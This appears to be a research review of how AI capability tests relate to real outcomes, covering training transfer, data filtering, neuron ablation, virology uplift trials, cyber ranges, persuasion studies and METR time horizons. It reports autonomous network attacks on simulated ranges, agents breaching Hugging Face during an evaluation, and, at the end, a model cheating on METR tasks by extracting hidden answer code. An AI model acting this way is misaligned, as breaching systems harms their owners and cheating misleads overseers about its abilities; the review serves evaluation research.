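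The comparison in this table is biased towards showing logic and puzzles as separate abilities, because each was tested on the same kind of problem used in training. All the logic problems, in both training and testing, involve working out who always lies and who always tells the truth. The puzzle test drew on the same collection as the puzzle training. The large gains on these two tests therefore show only that the training carries over to new items of the same kind. Only the mathematics and science tests came from different sources than the training problems.

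The science column is also weak evidence, because its nine-point gain may consist entirely of the model giving more answers in a form the scoring program could read. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, yet the model scored about 10% before mathematics training and only 20% after it. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes the same effect during training, where rewards rose sharply at first as models learned the required format. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports the opposite effect, in which training on code made a base model's output so rigid that the scoring program often could not extract its answers to other kinds of question.

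*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tried to exclude this explanation within mathematics. Its models were trained to find counterexamples to false theorems, using data that contained no problems from the standard tests and did not teach their answer formats. The score on MATH-500 still rose from 13% to 65%. This is some evidence that skills carry over between kinds of mathematics, although the starting score was so low that the model may have improved by learning to finish its answers more clearly.

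Other experiments suggest that models can improve at mathematics without practising it. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models answered ordinary chat requests, and a second model rewarded them for good answers. Their mathematics and coding scores improved nearly as much as with training on mathematics. *REASONING GYM* found that training a small model on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model remained poor at the games. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained larger models in six subjects and found that mathematics, code and science, all common in the original training data, readily improved after training in other subjects. Someone who saw only that practising mathematics raised several mathematics scores could easily mistake this general effect for a gain in a specifically mathematical ability.

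Training in one subject can also lower scores in others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 1.7 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 0.3 points, and the gap grew as training went on. The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 41% in science. The opposite order gave 25%, compared with 38% after science training alone.

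The same training may even raise scores in one model and lower them in another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model on the same mathematics data, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. Much of the evidence for broad gains comes from Qwen models, so a forecaster should be cautious about expecting the same gains in other models.

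### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Removing a subject from a model's training data tests whether its other abilities depend on that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents that could teach hazardous biology. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main dataset. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, so less training could not explain a difference in their scores.

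O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which tests related facts that are not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice version, only slightly below the 50% at which the researchers stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question text. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options.

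The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions, but the effect was smaller. The researchers saw no overall loss in abilities outside biology. Their tests covered 53 non-biological subjects from MMLU, everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and predicting the last word of a long passage (LAMBADA).

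The filter removed knowledge but left general skills in place. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models answered well. Low scores on the closed-book test therefore show that a model lacks certain facts, not that it couldn't reason about them if it had them. "Biological capability" combines at least two abilities that an experiment can separate, knowing the facts and reasoning about them, so a forecast has to specify whether the model will have access to the relevant information.

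Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer distinction by filtering medicine out of the training data and keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for truly dangerous capabilities, which their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have. Their best method removed single tokens (words and word fragments) rather than whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on MMLU questions in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, while their answers to ordinary requests were not much worse.

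Scores in medicine and biology would almost certainly correlate strongly across ordinary models, because stronger models tend to do better at both. This experiment still separated the two, so a strong correlation between abilities doesn't mean that a model must gain or lose them together. Stricter filtering also made mid-sized models worse at predicting biology texts, so the separation was incomplete. Filtering single tokens reduced this side effect, which suggests that it came partly from discarding whole documents that contained useful biology.

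Both experiments are better evidence that a subject can be separated from a model's other abilities than that its topics form a unit, because the researchers removed the whole subject and then tested all of it. O'Brien and colleagues even drew their blocklist from documents that the makers of WMDP had collected. To test whether hazardous biology is a unit, they would have to remove one topic, such as work on viruses, and see whether scores on the other topics fell too.

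*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes it as an open question whether these results hold for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. It also describes another method, which concentrates the relevant knowledge in a small part of the network during training so that the developer can delete that part. Comparing the same model with and without that part would be cleaner than comparing models from two separate training runs.

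### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers can also look for a shared basis inside a trained model. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a task-specific attention head as one whose removal greatly reduces performance on that task but hardly affects unrelated ones. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. If the parts that matter for one task in a category also matter for the others, the category has a shared basis in the model.

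Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, carried out the broadest of these tests, on six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 short tasks in four categories that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's importance as

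importance = (a − a′) × g

where a and a′ are the neuron's activity on the two prompts, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that activity. A neuron with activities of 2.0 and 0.5 and a g of 0.4 has an importance of 0.6. A neuron that reacts to the change without affecting the answer has an importance near zero.

The researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons that were most important for one task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. While the model worked on a different task, they replaced the activity of these neurons with the values from the other prompt in that task's pair. The table gives the average fall in accuracy from a starting level between 81% and 85%.

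| Category | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the category (points) | Fall on tasks outside it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language (grammar and word meaning) | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within categories and 2.5 points across them. The difference was clear in every model and in every category except social reasoning, where it could be due to chance. Because the researchers set the categories in advance, the results could have contradicted them. When a computer grouped the tasks only by their shared neurons, it largely reproduced the four categories. GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to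 explain the finer divisions.

The overall figure somewhat overstates the support for the categories, because formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 within-category pairs of tasks, and eight of its 20 tasks are sums of a few closely related kinds, written in digits or in words. If the four categories counted equally, the average fall within them would be 19 points. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one prompt layout, so some of the shared neurons may handle the layout rather than the physics.

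The size of the effect also depends on the method, because the replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer rather than only removing information. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, the fall within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the fall within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Both falls were still larger than those outside the category.

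In the same model, disturbing 5% of neurons instead of 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43 points on tasks in the same category and 17 points on tasks in other categories. So the most important neurons are fairly specialised, but many of the others serve several kinds of task. This fits the correlation studies, which found a large general component and smaller differences between subjects.

Experiments on attention heads also found a mixture of specialised and shared components. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) compared switching off heads linked to one function with switching off the same number of random heads, and losing the linked heads reduced performance much more. It also switched off the heads for finding information in a text while testing recall of stored knowledge, and vice versa. Each of these two functions declined most when its own heads were switched off, but some other functions were spread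 widely through the model.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found that removing a few heads can also markedly improve performance on a task, which suggests that components useful for one task can interfere with another. This may help explain why mathematics training sometimes harms coding, even though Han and colleagues found that the two share many neurons. Training that alters shared components will affect performance on both tasks, but it need not improve both.

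Results from tiny models may also not hold in larger ones. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), removing heads that help with ambiguous words had about 30 times as much effect in a model with 14 million parameters as in one with 410 million, possibly because larger models have spare components that do the same work. If so, a small effect in a large model does not prove that the removed component is unimportant.

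This evidence comes closer than correlations do to meeting Borsboom's causal account of validity, and it concerns broader abilities than the mechanisms Freiesleben mentions. But the tasks are simple. The code tasks, for example, involve giving the output of a few lines of Python, which is much simpler than writing a large program or attacking a network.

### Which categories behave as units

The evidence is strongest for treating formal reasoning as one category, because arithmetic, logic and code depend on many of the same neurons in six models. It is weaker for treating mathematics as its own category, because mathematics shares these neurons with code and logic, and its scores rise after training in subjects as different as science and puzzles. An evaluator who wants a category with a common basis might therefore do better to combine mathematics, logic and simple code. Even then, training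 on one may not improve the others.

Grammar and word meaning also behave as a single ability, although eight short tasks are weak evidence about reading long documents. Reasoning in general does not, because the neurons for formal, physical and social problems are mostly different. It is unclear whether even social reasoning is a single ability.

A model can lack medical knowledge or hazardous biological knowledge but be otherwise normal. Categories for subjects like these can add the most information to a general score. The filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues would score about the same on a general index, and only a biology test would show which one had the hazardous knowledge. The category would add less if every developer treated the subject the same way.

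None of these experiments changed a model's skill at cyber offence or persuasion and then measured its other dangerous capabilities. The filtering results give some reason to doubt that hazardous biology shares a special mechanism with cyber offence or persuasion, since removing it left general abilities intact. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same cyber and persuasion tasks would test this directly. If their scores did not differ, a model's biology score would not improve predictions of the other two abilities beyond what a general score already allows.

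## Biology, cyber and persuasion tests compared with real outcomes

Evaluators use dangerous-capability tests to forecast events they hope will never happen, so they can rarely check the forecasts directly. Researchers instead compare scores with safer stand-ins, such as novices' success at supervised laboratory work or a model's progress through a simulated network.

| Category | What the usual tests measure | Outcome they should forecast | Closest comparison so far |
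|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A model's answers to written questions about laboratory work | How much further a novice gets with a model's help | A randomised trial in a laboratory |
| Cyber | A model's success at self-contained hacking tasks | Whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a real network | Simulated networks without defenders |
| Persuasion | Changes in people's stated opinions after a conversation | Changes in what people do | Petition signatures and small donations |

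### Written virology tests and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, although some of the knowledge it tests could be misused. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions and uses the 107 that need no images. Virology experts scored 21.1% on these. The report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which contains similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons.

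A model that scored 40% on the text questions would be well ahead of the experts on this test, but might still be little help to a beginner at a laboratory bench. The relevant outcome is uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Uplift also depends on how far the person would get with a search engine, how skilled they are with their hands, and whether they notice when the model is wrong, none of which the model's test score measures.

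*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

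| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The last row comes from a survey in which subject experts and experienced forecasters expected the models to add 15 percentage points. In the trial, slightly fewer people finished with a model than without one. The numbers are small, but a rough calculation puts the true difference between about −10 and +7 points, so the trial contradicts the forecast under these conditions. It is much less informative about relative gains. Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

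Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with a model, but the data are compatible with anything from 15% to 52%. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The models therefore probably helped people get started and make progress, although few finished the tasks.

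### Why the trial does not settle whether virology tests work

Hong and colleagues suggest that one main reason strong test results did not lead to more completed work is that experts write the test questions in technical language. Experts can also spot a wrong answer or ask a better follow-up question, while a novice may be unable to do either. In molecular cloning, for example, the models often gave incorrect answers, and participants who used them requested the right materials no more often than the others.

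The second is elicitation. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although images could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone may not be enough. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better.

These explanations suggest that a written test could predict uplift for some people and tasks but not for others. A model with a high VCT score might greatly help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of information, but the same answers might be much less useful to a beginner who cannot keep cells alive.

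The trial can't show whether models with higher VCT scores give more uplift, because it did not compare models. Participants could switch between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models, which the researchers chose partly for their high scores on VCT and similar tests, so the trial gives a single estimate for a group of strong models. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with clearly different scores. If 6.6% of people completed the core tasks with the weaker model, a trial would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the stronger model doubled that rate.

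The models are also out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and developers have released much stronger models since. A later model might avoid the errors that held people back, and users may have become better at asking for help. But if manual skill was the main obstacle, even a model with a much higher VCT score might help little. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it neither confirms nor refutes what the tests suggest about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

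The results also do not show how often a novice could complete a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. Someone working outside the trial would face more obstacles, but might also have more time or expert help.

### From security questions to simulated attacks

Cyber evaluators can get closer to measuring real outcomes because they can let a model attack a practice system by itself. Their tests still vary in how closely they resemble a real attack, and questions about security resemble one the least. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers authorised attacks that use language models to look for weaknesses, finds that high knowledge scores do not imply an ability to solve tasks, and that the main difficulty is applying the knowledge.

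Capture-the-flag exercises test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack to retrieve hidden text, but models can sometimes find the text without the intended attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined records of six models' attempts and separated genuine solutions from shortcuts. The models reached the stage of exploiting a weakness in 89% of genuine solutions but only 42% of shortcuts. On Cybench, a widely used benchmark, a median of 62% of successes were genuine. A score that counts every retrieved text as a success can therefore overstate how well a model would do where no shortcut exists.

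The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the cyber skills of advanced models with "narrow" tasks and with simulated networks called cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Most are short, but the longest would take a human expert about 12 hours. The ranges require a model to combine many such skills. The main range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely.

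Completion rates on this range rose quickly in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts in which it finished the 32-step attack | Average steps completed |
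|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given as a number |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given as a number |

### Did the narrow tasks predict these results?

Scores on the narrow tasks predicted the general direction of results on the cyber range, but release dates alone would have given the same prediction. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks in April, when no model had solved any before April 2025, and it got further through the range than older models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released over 18 months, and almost any difficult test would have ranked the newer ones higher over that period.

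By May, the narrow tasks no longer separated the two best models. Six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth when AISI removed a limit on computing. On the 32-step range, however, the newer Mythos Preview finished twice as often as GPT-5.5.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every step is equally difficult and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 98.4% of steps would finish the 32-step attack about 60% of the time, while one that succeeds at 96.3% would finish about 30% of the time. A handful of narrow tasks could hardly reveal a difference of two percentage points. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step, but small differences in reliability still add up over a long attack.

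The difference between six and three successes could also be due to chance. If two equally good models each had a little under a 50% chance of finishing, then with ten attempts each they would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The first version of Mythos Preview also finished three times out of ten, so the range does not clearly distinguish it from either the newer version or GPT-5.5.

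Another cyber benchmark separates the two models better. ExploitGym has 898 tasks that require a model to write a complete working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 of them and GPT-5.5 solved 120, or about 17% and 13%. A gap of 37 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. But both models scored nearly 100% on AISI's longest narrow tasks, so a percentage labelled "cyber" means little without the name of the test.

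AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part, so the failure was not good evidence of how well it could attack such equipment. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Open and closed models

A comparison of open and closed models is a clearer case of narrow scores being too optimistic. Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two Chinese open models with closed models that had similar results.

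| Open model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on the 32-step range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the ranges up to step 11 and then stalled, although a forecast based on the narrow tasks would have expected it to do as well. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the open models lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If they lacked the planning ability, the forecast failed because of something other than narrow cyber skill. Shevlane and colleagues listed long-horizon planning as a separate capability, and it would also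 matter for long tasks unrelated to hacking.

The tests also differ in computing budget. In this comparison, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for each attempt at the range. Performance on the ranges kept improving as the budget rose, so a test with a small budget may miss part of what a model can do with a large one. But raising the narrow-task limit to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models matched each open model on those tasks.

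The gap in months also depends on which models AISI tests and which tests it uses, so the next release can change it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, found that this newer Chinese model was still well behind the leading closed models. It did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

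AISI cautions that its July post covers only cyber tests, and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". AISI did not find that other abilities are unrelated to cyber ability, but the post is not evidence that open models are also four to seven months behind in biology or persuasion.

### Attacks outside the test

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a successful demonstration shows a model can do at least that much, while a failure is poor evidence that it can't do more. Mythos Preview finished the range, so AISI concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

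Some evidence comes from systems that nobody built as a test. AISI found that a frontier model with strong cyber capabilities could link five steps into an attack that would have given an ordinary user access to other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI says the skills involved are similar to those it tests in its cyber ranges, which makes the ranges more credible as a stand-in for real systems, although one success is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would work.

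In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident shows that models can cause a real breach, but one case isn't enough to establish how well a model's test scores predict the chance of a breach.

### Persuasion in experiments

Persuasion tests are closer to real outcomes than written biology questions are because they involve people. Researchers usually ask participants how far they agree with a statement, have them discuss it with a model, and ask again. The score is the change in agreement compared with a control group that discussed something else. However, many people who worry about AI persuasion are mainly concerned with later behaviour, such as how people vote or spend their money.

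*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including competitive debaters, in text conversations about ten British policy issues. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives effects in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

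| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their past conversations. They improved slightly, but the change could have been chance. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with its persuasive effect. A high score on this test may therefore be a poor predictor of persuasion in settings that limit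 message length, and perhaps also in speech, which the researchers did not test.

The final experiment measured real donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, more than three times the 6.6-point increase achieved by professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years, but text chat may have suited them less than their usual work.

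The model that did best in the opinion experiments also beat professionals at raising money. This supports using opinion tests to predict behaviour in broad terms, but only for small payments made immediately after the conversation. The fundraising experiment used one model, so it does not show whether models that score higher on opinion tests raise more money.

### Opinions as a guide to behaviour

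In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

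These correlations are very uncertain. With 15 combinations, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies the range is even wider. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

Telling a model to provide plenty of information was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for winning signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several methods. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Changing minds and getting supporters to act may therefore need different skills, even though both are called "persuasion".

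Opinion scores taken immediately after a conversation also exaggerate lasting effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debating and canvassing experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Someone forecasting a model's effect on an election several months away would therefore need to know how often people would talk to it, as well as how persuasive it was in one conversation.

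### Model size and later training

If persuasiveness simply followed general ability, a separate persuasion test would add little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this indirectly in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. It compared persuasiveness with scale, measured by the computing power used in a model's original training. Across the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect.

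The relationship was clearest, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that developers had trained further with their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 points and could easily have been zero. One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Based on the overall trend, gaining that much from scale alone would take about 160 times as much computing power. The difference must therefore come largely from later training, so someone who knew only the original model's size would have missed it.

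To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and used the reply it chose. This raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. For models that developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only about 0.6 points.

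A model can therefore be more persuasive than we would expect from its size. But size is only a rough measure of general ability, and the later training that made GPT-4o more persuasive may also have improved its other abilities. The experiment with the small Llama model is stronger evidence of a gain specific to persuasion, because choosing persuasive replies would probably not help it solve cyber tasks. Giving both versions cyber and biology tests would have shown whether the gain was limited to persuasion.

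### Does one danger predict the others?

None of the studies compared here tests whether a high result in one of the three areas should raise a forecaster's estimates for the other two when the forecaster already knows the model's general ability. Hong and colleagues studied only biology, AISI's comparisons cover only cyber, and the persuasion experiments included no biology or cyber tests.

Researchers could test it by giving many models a general test and a test in each area, and calculating partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related after an adjustment for a third. For cyber and biology it is

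(r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between cyber and biology, r₁₃ the correlation between cyber and the general score, and r₂₃ the correlation between biology and the general score.

The correlation between cyber and biology scores doesn't by itself show whether the cyber score helps predict the biology score once the general score is known. Suppose the two correlate at 0.8. If each also correlates at 0.9 with the general score, their partial correlation controlling for the general score is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, and a high cyber score is no reason to expect a higher biology score than the general score already suggests. If each correlates at only 0.7 with the general score, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.61, and the cyber score would improve the prediction.

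The general score would have to come from tests outside the three areas and be fairly accurate. Otherwise, some of the general ability it missed would look like a special link between the dangers. The number of models also matters. With 20 models, the estimated partial correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.45 and 0.45 even if the true value were zero. With 100, the range would narrow to about −0.2 to 0.2, but the models should not all be versions of a few closely related ones.

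A persuasion study of this size would be expensive but feasible, since the 2025 experiments included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. In biology, running a separate eight-week laboratory trial for each model would be impractical, so researchers would have to rely on written scores. Even if those scores were strongly linked to cyber or persuasion results, they would not show how much the models help people in a laboratory.

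## Software and research tests compared with real work

Researchers can check software and research tests against real outcomes more easily than tests of dangerous capabilities, because companies use AI models for software and research every day. Researchers can compare scores with the code a project accepts, the products a company releases and the findings other scientists consider sound. METR's time horizon is the best-known of these scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index predicted it fairly well.

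### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The time horizon measures models by the length of task they can complete. The researchers combined two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

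METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

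chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports the shorter task length at which that chance is 80%.

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. With a slope of 0.6, about the average in METR's data, the curve gives GPT-5 a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 38% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance is 80% for a task of about 28 minutes. All these task lengths are the time a person would need. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

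The curve describes an average over many tasks, so a task's length only roughly predicts whether a model will complete it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Forecasts about later models

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Later models have continued to improve, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how fast. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it to be on trend, but the true value could have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

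In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) checked her own forecast. In January 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. After a year, this would reach about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or 40 if it doubled every four. Cotra, who now works at METR, chose 24 hours as her central forecast for the end of the year. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative.

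Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the slower and faster trends would have predicted similar horizons for it, about 6.4 and 7.7 hours. METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and includes both, so the result is little evidence for either trend over the other. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, also thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. METR has since warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

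Equal proportional increases in human time may also not be equally hard for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw models move quickly from 3 to 30 minutes could overestimate their later progress.

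### When a model cheats on the tasks

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

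| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the analysis | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

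Counting cheating as failure makes sense for predicting useful work, because a real task rarely has a hidden answer to copy. But it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. Someone worried about a model getting round restrictions would learn more from the cheating than from any of the three horizons.

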